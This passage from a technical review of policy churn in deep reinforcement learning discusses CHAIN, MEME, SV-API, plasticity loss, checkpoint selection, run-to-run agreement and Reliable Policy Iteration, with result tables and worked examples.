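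CHAIN's largest gains came with bigger networks, which increase PPO's policy churn and often lower its scores. On Ant, a four-legged robot, PPO with networks four times wider than usual scored 3,014 after 10 million steps, and adding CHAIN raised the score to 4,917, over six seeds. The standard errors were 224 and 109, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. On Humanoid, the same change raised the score from 2,998 to 4,831. The gain was much smaller on Walker2d with networks eight times deeper, where the score rose from 3,058 to 3,324, with standard errors of 300 and 256.

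CHAIN also had mixed results in offline learning, where the agent trains only on a fixed dataset. Tang and Berseth tested it with the offline algorithm IQL on six tasks in which an ant robot has to find its way through a maze. They also tried training IQL's value networks first, then freezing them while training the policy. They averaged all scores over twelve seeds.

| Antmaze task | IQL | With policy penalty | With value penalty | Policy trained on frozen values |
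|---|---|---|---|---|
| umaze | 77.00 | 84.44 | 83.33 | 60.00 |
| umaze-diverse | 54.25 | 62.50 | 71.67 | 55.00 |
| medium-play | 65.75 | 72.50 | 70.00 | 52.50 |
| medium-diverse | 73.75 | 76.67 | 66.67 | 53.33 |
| large-play | 42.00 | 50.00 | 43.33 | 17.50 |
| large-diverse | 30.25 | 26.67 | 31.67 | 5.83 |

The policy penalty raised five of the six scores and lowered the one on large-diverse from 30.25 to 26.67. Each difference is at most about 1.3 times its standard error, so each one is weak evidence that the penalty helped or hurt.

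There is stronger evidence that freezing the values hurt. On the two large mazes, the score fell by more than half, far more than chance would explain. If changing values mainly disturbed the policy's training, freezing them should have helped. Tang and Berseth find the result hard to explain, but guess that the difference lies in how the policy generalises to states outside the dataset.

IQL also has no complete chain effect, because its value networks train without using the policy's actions, so any benefit from the policy penalty must come from steadier policy training alone. An improved score doesn't by itself show that CHAIN has broken a cycle between values and policy.

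### Less churn or slower learning?

A penalty on changing outputs may simply slow the agent down, which a lower learning rate could do more cheaply. Tang and Berseth tested this by training agents without CHAIN at lower learning rates. They also varied how fast the target network follows the online one. These are the average final scores over six seeds:

| Setting | DoubleDQN, Asterix | DoubleDQN, Freeway | TD3, Walker2d | TD3, Ant |
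|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 15.1 | 49.2 | 4,059 | 3,069 |
| Learning rate ÷ 2 | 19.3 | 55.8 | 2,775 | 2,409 |
| Learning rate ÷ 10 | 16.2 | 49.2 | 1,314 | 1,024 |
| Target update rate ÷ 5 | 11.4 | 50.8 | 3,170 | 3,375 |
| Target update rate × 5 | 18.3 | 54.3 | 4,057 | 2,743 |

The CHAIN paper concludes that lowering the learning rate can't solve churn. This is convincing for TD3, whose scores fell sharply at lower learning rates. But halving DoubleDQN's learning rate raised its score by 28% on Asterix and 13% on Freeway. At least some of CHAIN's benefit on MinAtar could therefore come from smaller effective steps. A fairer comparison would tune the learning rate separately with and without CHAIN, and report churn as well as scores.

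The PPO results are harder to explain this way. Tang and Berseth had already found that larger networks did better with lower learning rates, so by default they divided the rate by the square root of the factor by which they enlarged the network. Networks four times wider therefore trained at half the usual rate, both with and without CHAIN. CHAIN improved performance on Ant beyond what this lower rate achieved, although an even lower rate might have produced some of the same gain.

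### Shortened returns and MEME's distilled policy

Multi-step methods pass information about a reward back along a whole stored sequence in one update, while one-step Q-learning passes it back one state at a time. Cautious algorithms cut a sequence short where the current policy disagrees with the older one that chose the actions, so churn leads to more cuts. Cutting the sequence is a form of off-policy correction, which adjusts for the difference between the two policies.

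Watkins's Q(λ), a classic method, weights information from $k$ steps ahead by $\gamma^k\lambda_0\lambda_1\cdots\lambda_{k-1}$. Each coefficient $\lambda_i$ is a constant $\lambda$ if the stored action is still greedy and 0 if it isn't, so a single 0 removes all information from later steps. If churn has changed the greedy action in 10% of states, independently of one another, a reward 20 steps ahead has a nonzero weight only $0.9^{20} \approx 12\%$ of the time.

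The targets also become less consistent, because the same stored sequence may stop after three steps at one update and after fifteen at another, depending on which actions are greedy at the time. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) gives both problems as reasons to protect an agent from policy churn. The paper's agent, MEME, builds on Agent57, the first agent to beat a human benchmark on all 57 Atari games in a standard set.

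MEME relaxes the rule for cutting sequences, so a sequence can continue past a stored action whose value is slightly below the best. The coefficient is $\lambda$ times the probability that the stored action's value is no more than 1% below that of an action drawn from the current policy. Suppose left has a value of 1.00, right has a value of 0.995, and the stored action is right. Watkins's method cuts the sequence there, but MEME continues it with the full coefficient $\lambda$. This prevents many cuts at near-ties, where churn is most likely.

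MEME also has a separate output for its policy, which Kapturowski and colleagues train by "policy distillation" to imitate the agent's own ε-greedy choices. The main part of the loss is

$$L_\pi = -\sum_{a,t} \mathcal{G}_\epsilon(Q(x_t,a))\,\log \pi_{\text{dist}}(a|x_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the state and $\mathcal{G}_\epsilon(Q)$ gives almost all the probability to the greedy action. The agent leaves a time step out of this loss if the distilled policy there has already moved too far from its older copy in the target network.

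A distilled policy that imitates a changing greedy action averages out the changes. If left is the greedy action in some state after 60% of recent updates and right after the other 40%, the distilled policy will tend towards probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Apart from occasional random actions, MEME takes the action with the highest probability, so it keeps going left even when a single update makes right the greedy action. When it calculates returns, it sharpens the probabilities with a temperature of 0.25, which changes 0.6 and 0.4 to about 0.84 and 0.16. A stored move to the right therefore keeps some weight even if right is clearly outside the 1% tolerance.

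MEME beat the human benchmark on all 57 games within 390 million frames, while Agent57 needed 78 billion. Most of this improvement can't be due to reducing churn, because MEME has many other changes. Kapturowski and colleagues removed the changes separately on eight games, with three seeds each. Without distillation, learning was slower on some games and more likely to get stuck on others. Performance fell most when they removed a limit on value updates and took the targets from the target network instead of the online network.

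Distillation may help MEME partly by averaging over different networks, and not only by reducing churn. MEME randomly skips some of its network's layers during training, so its Q-values behave like those of a group of slightly different networks. The distilled policy averages over this group as well as over recent updates, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two kinds of averaging.

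### Waiting for the values to settle

Sandhu and Parr (2026), in *Approximate Next Policy Sampling*, propose delaying changes to the policy that the agent is evaluating. Their starting point is the performance-difference identity, which depends on the states that the new policy will visit. An agent's value estimates may be accurate where its current policy goes and wrong where the next one will go. They prove that the improvement from switching policies is at least

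$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\text{estimated advantage} - \text{value error}\right)$$

with both averages taken over the state-action pairs that the new policy visits. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an estimated advantage of 0.02 and an average error of 0.03, the new policy could be worse by 1. If the error were 0.005, the new policy would be better by at least 1.5.

The usual remedy is to keep policy changes small, so that the new policy visits nearly the same states. But Sandhu and Parr calculate that, at $\gamma = 0.99$, the theoretical guarantee requires the policy to change by less than 0.25% in every state. PPO and similar methods make much larger changes in practice.

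An alternative, Stable Value Approximate Policy Iteration (SV-API), uses two policies. A behavioural policy collects data and keeps improving, while the value estimates continue to describe a fixed target policy. The behavioural policy gradually moves towards the states that the next target policy is likely to visit. The agent makes the behavioural policy its new target policy once the value estimates stop changing much, or after a maximum waiting time so that it doesn't stall. The earlier acting-network experiment instead held the behaviour fixed for a while and let the learning targets change as usual.

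In a small maze of four rooms, ordinary PPO, which lacks the delay, changed its policy while its value estimates were still poor. It then avoided rarely visited areas whose values were wrong, so it never collected the data to correct them. Sandhu and Parr describe this as value churn followed by forgetting. SV-API kept its first target policy until round 30, explored more of the maze and eventually found the best policy.

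PPO with this method had a higher average score than ordinary PPO on 11 of 16 Atari games, with five seeds per game. It was significantly better on six games and significantly worse on none, at a threshold of $p = 0.1$. With 16 tests, chance alone would produce one or two significant differences, so six in the same direction suggest a real benefit. But the typical gain was small, with a median score of 105% of PPO's. A simpler version that changed the target policy every nine rounds had a median of 104% but an average of 133%, because scores rose a lot on a few games.

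The method did little to improve scores in continuous control. Over twelve seeds, the version that waits for stable values had a median score of 100.2% of PPO's, and the version with fixed intervals had 97.4%. Scores could fall on tasks such as Ant and Reacher, where PPO's policy becomes nearly deterministic. Off-policy correction may again be the cause. The longer the target policy stays fixed, the more the behavioural policy can differ from it, and correcting for this difference makes the training targets noisier.

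SV-API was designed to deal with the mismatch between training data and the next policy. Most of its results concern scores and the size of policy updates. They show that steadier evaluation can help, but not how much of the benefit comes from less churn outside the batch.

### Churn and loss of plasticity

Churn may also affect whether an agent can still learn when its task changes. A network that loses plasticity gradually becomes worse at learning new tasks, even ones that a newly initialised network could learn well. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports this in DQN and in Rainbow, which adds several improvements to DQN. As the tasks kept changing, only a tiny fraction of the network's units still produced non-zero outputs, which left little for training to adjust.

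PPO-style agents, which learn from their own recent experience, have the problem too. Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that several remedies from other settings failed and sometimes did worse than no remedy. Methods they call "regenerative" worked consistently.

Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn*, connect this problem to churn through the neural tangent kernel. For a set of inputs, the kernels between all pairs form a matrix $N$. The diagonal entries describe how training on an input affects that same input, and the others describe side effects. If $e$ is the list of errors and the agent trains on every input at once, a small step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the errors to approximately

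$$e' = (I - \eta N)\,e$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Take two inputs, one whose output should rise by 1 and one whose output should fall by 1, so $e = (1,-1)$, and let $\eta = 0.1$. The effect of a step depends on the kernel matrix:

| Kernel matrix | Side effects | Errors after one step |
|---|---|---|
| $\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$ | None | (0.9, −0.9) |
| $\begin{pmatrix}1&0.9\\0.9&1\end{pmatrix}$ | Large | (0.99, −0.99) |
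| $\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$ | As large as the intended change | (1, −1) |

In the second case, training on the first input alone would raise its output by 0.1 and the other output by 0.09, although the other output should fall. The two corrections almost cancel, so learning is ten times slower. In the third case, they cancel completely. The matrix in this case has rank 1 instead of 2, so the network can only move the two outputs together, which causes both the high churn and the inability to learn the new task.

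Tang and colleagues argue that churn gets worse over a series of tasks. Training tends to find simple solutions that treat many inputs alike, which makes the gradients for those inputs more similar and lowers the rank of the kernel matrix. The next task starts from this network, so updates have larger side effects and the network can learn in fewer directions. They describe a vicious cycle of falling rank and rising churn. The formula explains why the two should occur together, but doesn't prove that churn causes the fall in rank.

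Their method, C-CHAIN, keeps CHAIN's penalty active throughout the series of tasks. In theory, the penalty pushes the side-effect entries of the matrix towards zero and adjusts the size of the usual training step. On Starpilot, a game from the ProcGen collection, ordinary PPO's kernel rank was unstable and fell over time while the side-effect entries grew. With C-CHAIN, the rank stayed high and the entries stayed small.

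The main experiments covered 16 ProcGen games with six seeds each. An agent played five levels of a game in turn, for 2 million steps per level. C-CHAIN had the highest average score of the eight continual methods on 14 of the 16 games. Summed over all games, ordinary PPO scored 55.0, restarting PPO from a new network at each level scored 70.8, the best competing method scored 77.3 and C-CHAIN scored 101.8. C-CHAIN could beat restarting because it kept useful skills from earlier levels and reduced plasticity loss within each level.

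C-CHAIN's advantage was less clear on four simple control tasks, where it came first only on MountainCar. L2 Init, which penalises distance from the initial weights, did much better on CartPole, scoring 266 to C-CHAIN's 160. C-CHAIN still had the best total because its lead on MountainCar was large and the total adds raw scores from tasks with different scales.

The method also worked with other agents and tasks. Over twelve seeds, it raised DoubleDQN's average score on a sequence of three MinAtar games from 22.0 to 29.5. In supervised learning on MNIST digits with changing labels or shuffled pixels, it improved on ordinary training but did worse than L2 Init and another method that limits the weights. Tang and colleagues suggest that churn matters more in reinforcement learning because of the chain effect. They also note that the MNIST tasks may have good solutions close to the initial weights,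 which would favour the competing methods.

One of their tests is also relevant to whether churn penalties merely slow learning. They split the penalty's gradient into a part along PPO's usual gradient and a part at right angles to it. Only the first part can directly shorten or lengthen the usual step. On Starpilot and Chaser, each part helped when used alone, but the second helped more. So a smaller step size is not the main reason for the improvement, at least in these two games.

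Changing the network's structure may have similar benefits. *Mitigating Plasticity Loss through Architectural Design in Continual Learning* introduces layers that mix a fixed pathway with a trainable one, and proves that this design limits churn and prevents the kernel's rank from collapsing. The design performed about as well as leading methods that alter the training process, and also worked when combined with them.

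### Stable outputs don't guarantee learning

A network can have little churn and still be unable to learn. Suppose the kernel matrix in the two-input example is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.01&0\\0&0.01\end{pmatrix}$$

Training on one input has no effect on the other, and the rank is full, but each step removes only 0.1% of the error. If the agent has 100 steps before the next task, it will remove less than 10%.

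Prakash, He and colleagues (2026) make this point more generally in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*. They analyse a simplified network in which the set of active units is fixed for each input. The eigenvalues of the kernel matrix determine how fast the error shrinks in each direction, so the network learns a new task in the time available only if most of its error lies in directions with large enough eigenvalues. Once too few such directions remain, learning fails even if the outputs are stable.

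Prakash and colleagues link a network's failure to learn new tasks to the curvature of the loss function, which falls to nearly zero in most directions before the failure occurs. Several existing remedies prevent this drop in curvature, although they were designed to address other causes, such as inactive units or growing weights. Prakash and colleagues' own method penalizes large weights and adds a second penalty to keep the network's internal features varied.

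This doesn't contradict the C-CHAIN results, because a churn penalty can preserve plasticity if strong side effects are preventing the network from learning. But low churn doesn't reliably show that a network can still learn, since a network that has nearly stopped responding to training also has low churn. The collapsed Freeway runs described earlier similarly had little churn and no useful play.

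### What else these agents used for exploration

The benefits of reducing churn seem to conflict with Schaul and colleagues' evidence that churn helps exploration. But their DoubleDQN agents usually collapsed only when they lost both churn in their behaviour and random actions. The later experiments kept some other source of varied experience, or didn't need one:

| Experiment | Other source of varied experience |
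|---|---|
| CHAIN with DoubleDQN on MinAtar | ε fell from 1 to 0.1 over 500,000 steps and stayed there |
| CHAIN and C-CHAIN with PPO | Random draws from the policy's action probabilities |
| CHAIN with TD3 | 5,000 random steps, then random noise added to actions |
| CHAIN with SAC | 5,000 random steps, then random draws with a bonus for varied actions |
| CHAIN with offline agents | A fixed dataset, so no exploration |
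| MEME | Rewards for novelty, 16 policies with different levels of curiosity, and random actions |
| SV-API with PPO | A behavioural policy that kept changing, with random draws and a bonus for varied actions |

On MinAtar, DoubleDQN took ten times as many random actions late in training as the standard Atari agent, which uses ε = 0.01, so its churn could probably be reduced a lot without leaving it short of new experience. The acting-network result also suggests that exploration requires only a small fraction of DoubleDQN's switches. The two sets of findings are therefore compatible, because reducing churn can improve learning as long as the agent's experience stays varied enough.

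The offline results fit this account, though the evidence is weak. In offline training the data never change, so churn can't provide useful exploration. Earlier forked-learner experiments showed that churn stays high even when the learner has no influence on its data. If churn harms offline training, a penalty on churn should be able to lessen the harm without reducing useful exploration.

In MountainCar, Tang and colleagues found that C-CHAIN learned slowly at first, while ordinary PPO learned faster and then collapsed. They suggest that reducing churn may have slowed the spread of exploratory behaviour from one state to others. C-CHAIN still had the better average over the whole run, −246 compared with −347.

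To test directly whether CHAIN reduces exploration, researchers could train DoubleDQN with it and set ε to 0 after the usual random start. If scores fell, they could repeat the runs with data from a separate exploring agent. A recovery would show that CHAIN had reduced exploration, while continued low scores would suggest a problem with learning itself. Schaul and colleagues' successful runs with Advantage Learning at ε = 0 resemble the first part of this test, but Advantage Learning also changes the training targets.

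In MEME, Kapturowski and colleagues used different policies for collecting data and for testing. They tested with a running average of the network's recent weights, which improved scores on almost every game. They collected data with the latest weights because these produced more varied experience.

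## What churn means for trusting a trained policy

Policy churn stops when training stops. An agent that uses a frozen Q-network, always takes the greedy action and breaks ties in a fixed way will take the same action in a given state on its first day of use and a year later. If an agent keeps learning after release, its policy will keep churning.

A test result describes only the checkpoint tested. In DoubleDQN, the checkpoint one update later prefers a different action in about 9% of states. If both checkpoints get the same score, they do about equally well in common situations. But suppose a dangerous situation arises once in 1,000 episodes. A test of 100 episodes has about a 90% chance of missing it, so a checkpoint that handles it well and one that handles it badly will usually score the same.

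Testing one checkpoint and releasing another is therefore risky, even if both come from the same run and the score was flat between them. A network made by averaging the weights of several checkpoints is also a different policy from any of them, so it needs its own test.

### Choosing which checkpoint to keep

Many training programs return the last policy by default. To examine how good a choice this is, Echevarrieta and colleagues trained PPO on seven continuous-control tasks, from landing a spacecraft to making simulated robots walk, with 30 seeds per task. They estimated the true return of the policies produced during each run by playing each policy from the same 500 starting states.

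They measure how far the latest policy has fallen behind with a quantity called degradation:

$$\delta = \frac{\text{best} - \text{latest}}{\text{best} - \min(\text{latest},\ \text{mean})}$$

Here "best" and "mean" refer to the returns of all policies so far. If the best return is 300, the mean is 200 and the latest policy gets 250, degradation is (300 − 250)/(300 − 200) = 0.5. Degradation is 0 if the latest policy is the best yet, and 1 if that policy is no better than the mean. Median degradation ranged from 0.02 on the lunar lander to 0.44 on Walker2d, a two-legged robot, and tended to be higher on more complex tasks.

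The study compares three ways to choose a policy. The first keeps the last one. The second keeps the policy with the best average over the 50 most recent training episodes, some of which older policies may have played. The third, validation, pauses at intervals to play five separate episodes with the current policy and keeps the one with the best result. The validation episodes added about 20% to the amount of play. This table gives the share of comparisons that each method won, leaving out ties:

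| Comparison | Degradation below 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.75 | Above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation beats last policy | 66% | 95% | 100% |
| Validation beats training episodes | 75% | 88% | 92% |
| Training episodes beat last policy | 44% | 61% | 80% |

The top row is weaker evidence for validation than it looks, because high degradation means by definition that the last policy is far from the best. The middle row is better evidence, since it compares two methods that both search for a good policy.

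Keeping the last policy usually lost little accuracy, which the study measures from 0 for the worst policy in the run to 1 for the best. The last policy had a median accuracy of at least 0.75 in 20 of 21 combinations of task and training stage, and the policy chosen by validation did in all 21. But this scale is lenient. If the worst policy returned −100 and the best 300, a policy that returned only 200 would still score 0.75.

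Validation also made better use of training time. In 19 of the 21 combinations, the typical run was at least three quarters of the way through its iterations when it first reached the return of the policy that validation chose. The typical run first reached the last policy's return that late in only 6 combinations. In the other 15, it had found an equally good policy much earlier, sometimes because training continued long after the score levelled off.

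These results apply to value-based agents only by analogy, because PPO is an actor-critic method and on-policy, meaning it learns only from fresh experience. DoubleDQN goes through 12.5 million greedy policies in a run, so validation could test only a tiny fraction of them. Echevarrieta and colleagues expect that agents that reuse stored data may need to be validated less often to limit the overhead, and that this could make the selection less accurate.

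Choosing the checkpoint with the best test result also tends to overstate its performance. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true success rate of 50%, and each plays 100 test episodes. Each measured rate has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so the highest of the 20 will be about 59% on average. The chosen checkpoint's reported score should therefore come from a new set of episodes.

*BiGym 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of household tasks for humanoid robots, avoids this bias by reporting the average of each run's last five checkpoints, a rule fixed in advance. The best checkpoint scored higher than this average by 5.5 percentage points for one method and 13.6 for another, DEAS. Part of the gap was a real decline in performance, as in the dishwasher-closing task, where the DEAS runs peaked at 97.0% on average and ended at 27.2%. An engineer who wants a working robot would prefer the earlier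 checkpoint, but an average over late checkpoints more fairly describes what the training method reliably produces.

### When one update changes the return

Two checkpoints with the same return can differ in how easily another update would ruin them. Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, measured this for 600 policies on each of several simulated-robot tasks. The policies came from TD3, SAC and PPO, with 20 seeds per algorithm and ten checkpoints per seed. The researchers made 1,000 copies of each policy, gave each copy one update on a different random batch, and let it control the robot for up to 1,000 steps. Nothing in the simulator, the policy or the starting state was random, so any spread in the returns came from the updates.

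Policies with similar average returns differed widely in how much their returns varied after a single update. Rahn and colleagues counted an updated copy of a policy as a failure if its return fell below half the most common return among the copies. For some policies, up to roughly 10% of single updates led to such a failure.

A failing copy typically earned reward at the same rate as a successful one until it made a misstep and fell over or got stuck in a position that earned almost nothing. The more fragile policies often had visibly unstable gaits, some of which were faster than the stable ones. An update could cause a large loss without making the whole policy worse, because a slight change in the robot's movements was enough to tip it over.

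PPO agents on four Atari games also had widely varying returns after one update. The experiment had only five runs per game, and the distributions of returns often differed in shape from those of the robots. None of these tests counted switched actions, so they don't show how much churn a failure requires.

This sensitivity also appears without the noisy targets of reinforcement learning. Rahn and colleagues trained networks by supervised learning to copy the actions of TD3 policies, and these networks failed about as often after an update as the original policies did. A gait that is always close to falling may be fragile however the network learned it.

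A frozen policy receives no more updates, but Rahn and colleagues suspect that policies sensitive to small parameter changes may also perform badly when the real world differs slightly from the simulator. They suggest further tuning before release, and tested a procedure that rejects harmful updates. For each proposed update to a TD3 agent, the procedure samples possible next updates from both the old and the new policy and compares the average return in the worst cases. It discards the proposed update if the new policy's worst cases are clearly worse. Within 40 update steps, this reduced the failure rate more than ordinary training did, but each step requires a great deal of simulated play.

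Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Moments Matter*, looked for a cheaper method. They gave PPO a critic that predicts the whole distribution of future reward, and made it penalise states where this distribution has heavy tails, meaning unusually frequent extreme outcomes. The table gives the standard deviation of returns after one update, averaged over ten seeds:

| Task | PPO | PPO with rejected updates | PPO with heavy-tail penalty |
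|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 106 | 89 | 77 |
| HalfCheetah | 265 | 370 | 413 |
| Hopper | 234 | 207 | 58 |
| Walker2D | 799 | 643 | 196 |

The penalty narrowed the spread by about 75% on Walker2D and Hopper while keeping returns comparable, but widened it by more than half on HalfCheetah. Predicting the distribution without the penalty widened the spread on Walker2D to 1,246, so the improvement there came from the penalty.

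Jabs and colleagues propose that the penalty helps where the critic's values don't track the returns that updates produce. HalfCheetah, which had the strongest correlation between the two (0.74), fits this explanation. But Ant and Hopper had almost the same correlation (0.49 and 0.50), and the penalty narrowed the spread by 27% on one and 75% on the other. With only four tasks, the explanation is still a guess.

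How well a policy tolerates changes to its parameters can also depend on the training method. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) measures how far a policy's parameters can be perturbed before half of the perturbed copies can no longer do the task. Evolution strategies, which train by trying out random changes to the parameters, produced policies that tolerated 2.2 to 5.7 times as much perturbation as PPO's. The range comes from different definitions of failure, so a robustness figure means little without the threshold used to define failure.

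### Agreement between separate runs

Churn is change within one training run. Policies can also differ between runs, so an engineer who retrains an agent from scratch may get a policy unlike the old one, even if neither run churned near the end.

Rahn and colleagues mixed the weights of two policies in varying proportions. The mixtures often performed terribly when the policies came from different runs, but rarely when they came from the same run, even if hundreds of thousands of updates separated them. The researchers suggest that each run specialises in one family of behaviours. If so, churn within a run may mostly change the details of a strategy, while retraining can produce a new one. This also helps explain why averaging neighbouring checkpoints works.

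Hussing and colleagues tried to make separate runs agree. They start from a theorem about softmax policies, which become more random as the temperature $\tau$ rises. Let $D(s)$ be the largest difference between two runs' Q-values for any one action in state $s$. If both runs use the temperature

$$\tau(s) = \max\left\{\tau_{\min},\ \frac{D(s)}{\kappa}\right\}$$

then the KL divergence between their policies in that state is at most $2\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is a constant that the designer picks.

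The proof is short. The logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities for an action is

$$\ln\frac{\pi_1(a|s)}{\pi_2(a|s)} = \frac{Q_1(s,a)-Q_2(s,a)}{\tau} + \ln\frac{Z_2}{Z_1}$$

where $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are the sums that make each policy's probabilities add up to 1. The first term is at most $D/\tau$. Each term in the sum $Z_2$ is at most $e^{D/\tau}$ times its counterpart in $Z_1$, so the second term is also at most $D/\tau$. The KL divergence is the average of this logarithm under the first policy, which makes it at most $2D/\tau$, and the choice of temperature turns this into $2\kappa$.

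Suppose one run estimates 1.00 for left and 0.98 for right, and the other estimates the reverse. Their greedy policies disagree completely. Since $D = 0.02$, setting $\kappa = 0.1$ gives a temperature of 0.2. The first run then goes left with probability 0.525 and the second with probability 0.475, so the policy change is only 0.05. The KL divergence is about 0.005, far below the limit of 0.2.

The theorem's guarantee does not cover greedy policies, whose temperature is effectively zero. The randomness that makes softmax policies more alike can also be dangerous. If the two runs' ratings of an action differ by 1, the temperature in that state rises to 10. At that temperature, an action that both runs rate 5 points below the best still gets about 60% of the best action's probability.

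In practice, a run has no access to another run's Q-values. Hussing and colleagues therefore propose Q-value Expectile Disagreement (QED), which uses the disagreement between two critics inside a single run as a substitute. In each state, QED samples actions from the current policy, measures how far the critics differ on each, and takes an average weighted towards the larger differences. The temperature is this average divided by a constant $k$ and by the number of action dimensions, kept within set limits. A smaller $k$ makes policies more random and more alike. As the critics' estimates get closer, the temperature falls back to its usual level.

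Adding QED to two versions of SAC, with a suitable $k$ and ten seeds per task, produced the roughly hundredfold drop in divergence mentioned earlier, on 18 control tasks and with no loss of score. Pushing for the closest agreement lowered the score by roughly 5% in the more stable version, MAD-SAC, and by more than 10% in the other. QED also needed more experience to learn, because it keeps exploring until the critics agree.

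MAD-SAC cut the spread of returns between runs by up to half, but the other version did not, and some of its runs became unstable and failed to learn. So more similar behaviour doesn't always make scores more predictable.

Some evidence suggests that QED does more than add randomness. The actions taken by separate runs during play also became closer together, whereas independent random noise would have moved them further apart. At the lowest divergence, QED's average score was about 7% higher than that of agents with a fixed high temperature. On harder tasks, though, the KL divergence often stayed above 1, the level Hussing and colleagues consider important for similar behaviour over many steps.

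Agreement between runs doesn't show that the policies are right, because they may all share the same mistake. An engineer with several runs can use their disagreements to decide where to test, much as comparing retrained classifiers can show which predictions are likely to change after an update.

### Replicable learning

A stricter goal is for two runs to produce exactly the same policy. *Replicable Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Eaton, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) adopts a definition under which an algorithm is $\rho$-replicable if two runs give different outputs with probability at most $\rho$. The runs share their internal random numbers but collect their own data.

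Their main tool is to round the learned weights to a grid whose position both runs draw from the shared random numbers. Suppose two runs estimate a weight at 0.412 and 0.418, and the grid has intervals of width 0.1. The runs get different rounded values only if a grid line falls between the estimates, which happens with probability 0.006/0.1 = 6%. Otherwise both runs round to the midpoint of the same interval, which is at most 0.05 from either estimate. Wider intervals make agreement more likely but the weights less accurate.

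The random position of the grid matters because, with a fixed grid line at 0.415, these two runs would always disagree, however wide the intervals were.

The chances of a mismatch add up over the weights. If 100 weights each differ by 0.006, the bound on the probability of a mismatch exceeds 1 and so guarantees nothing. The runs then need much closer estimates, which require more data. In the theorem for linear regression, the required number of samples grows with the cube of the number of weights and roughly quadruples each time $\rho$ is halved.

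Eaton and colleagues extend this guarantee to reinforcement learning problems where the rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of known features. No such guarantee covers a deep Q-network, whose training can end at very different weights. Eaton and colleagues also tried neural-network policies inspired by the theory. Hussing and colleagues report that these policies increased agreement between runs on Atari, but the experiments covered only two environments.

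### What Reliable Policy Iteration guarantees

Even if every run is different, one might want a guarantee that updates within a run don't make the policy worse. Ordinary policy iteration provides this guarantee when values are stored in a table, but not with function approximation. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* (Eshwar, Thoppe and colleagues, 2025) recovers part of it with Reliable Policy Iteration (RPI).

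RPI changes how the agent evaluates its policy. Let $f_k$ be the current estimate of the Q-values and $\mu_k$ the current policy. Let $T_{\mu_k} f$ be the result of looking one step ahead: the immediate reward plus the discounted value, according to $f$, of what the policy does next. RPI picks the estimate

$$f_{k+1} \in \arg\max_{f}\ \|f - f_k\| \quad\text{subject to}\quad T_{\mu_k} f \ge f \ge f_k$$

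from those that the approximator can represent, and then switches to the greedy policy for $f_{k+1}$. The constraint on the right stops any estimate from falling. The one on the left keeps the estimates cautious. If looking one step ahead never lowers an estimate, looking further ahead never lowers it either, and looking ahead forever gives the policy's true value. So the estimate can't exceed the true value.

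The earlier two-state example of policy oscillation shows the effect. Staying in state 1 earns 1 per step, and a single weight $w$ sets the value of state 1 to $w$ and of state 2 to $2w$. We can apply the same constraints to these state values, starting from the policy of staying and $w = -5$. State 2 leads to state 1 without a reward, so the left constraint requires $0.9w \ge 2w$, and $w$ can't be above 0. RPI therefore moves $w$ to 0, where staying is greedy, and stops there instead of cycling. Staying is the best policy, although RPI estimates the values of both states as 0 and the true values are 10 and 9.

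RPI thus guarantees that its lower bound on the policy's value never falls, but the true value still can. For example, the bound for some state could rise from 5 to 6 while the true value drops from 9 to 7. The guarantee also doesn't limit how many actions an update may switch. RPI stops improving when the approximator can't represent a higher estimate that meets the constraints, which Eshwar and colleagues regard as the tradeoff for avoiding harmful updates.

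The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, a starting estimate that meets the left constraint, and a closed set of representable functions (one that contains its own limits). The algorithm also requires the exact rules of the environment and must solve the constrained problem for every state and action. A deep agent can do none of this exactly, so the practical version trains on sampled transitions and replaces the constraints with penalties. The guarantee therefore no longer strictly holds.

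RPI still worked well on small tasks. *Reliable Policy Iteration* (Eshwar, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) compared it with other agents on CartPole, where the highest possible discounted return is about 99.3. With two hidden layers of only eight units each, DQN and Double DQN lost more than half of their peak performance during training. Averaged over ten seeds, they ended at 42 and 22, while the RPI version of DQN ended at 85 and PPO at 90. With 256 units per layer, DQN ended at 75, Double DQN at 71, and both RPI and PPO at 99. The RPI agent's value estimates stayed below its actual returns, as the theory intends, whereas those of DQN and Double DQN were often above the highest possible return. The study doesn't report how often the greedy action switched, so we can't tell whether RPI reduces churn or only makes it less harmful.

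### Comparing two adjacent checkpoints

Without a guarantee, an engineer can check directly whether the switches between two checkpoints matter. Suppose checkpoint A of a warehouse robot has passed its tests, and checkpoint B is one update later. The engineer has a simulator, each trip takes 200 decisions, and rewards are not discounted. The performance-difference identity then gives the change in return per trip as a sum over the states where the action switched. Each term is the new action's advantage under A, multiplied by the average number of times B reaches that state in a trip.

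The engineer runs B many times, records the states, and finds those where A and B prefer different actions. For each such state, the engineer restarts the simulator there and compares the return from taking B's action once and then following A with the return from following A throughout. These invented figures show a possible result:

| Where the action switched | Visits per trip | Change in return per visit | Contribution |
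|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor, passing an empty spot on the other side | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Corridor, taking a slightly slower line | 4 | −0.005 | −0.020 |
| Busy junction, choosing a better gap | 0.5 | +0.04 | +0.020 |
| Person steps out from behind a shelf, robot no longer brakes | 0.0005 | −50 | −0.025 |
| Total | 16.5 | | −0.025 |

The two checkpoints disagree on about 8% of decisions, and nearly all of those disagreements are harmless. The gain at the junction cancels the loss in the corridor, so the whole net loss comes from a situation that occurs once in 2,000 trips.

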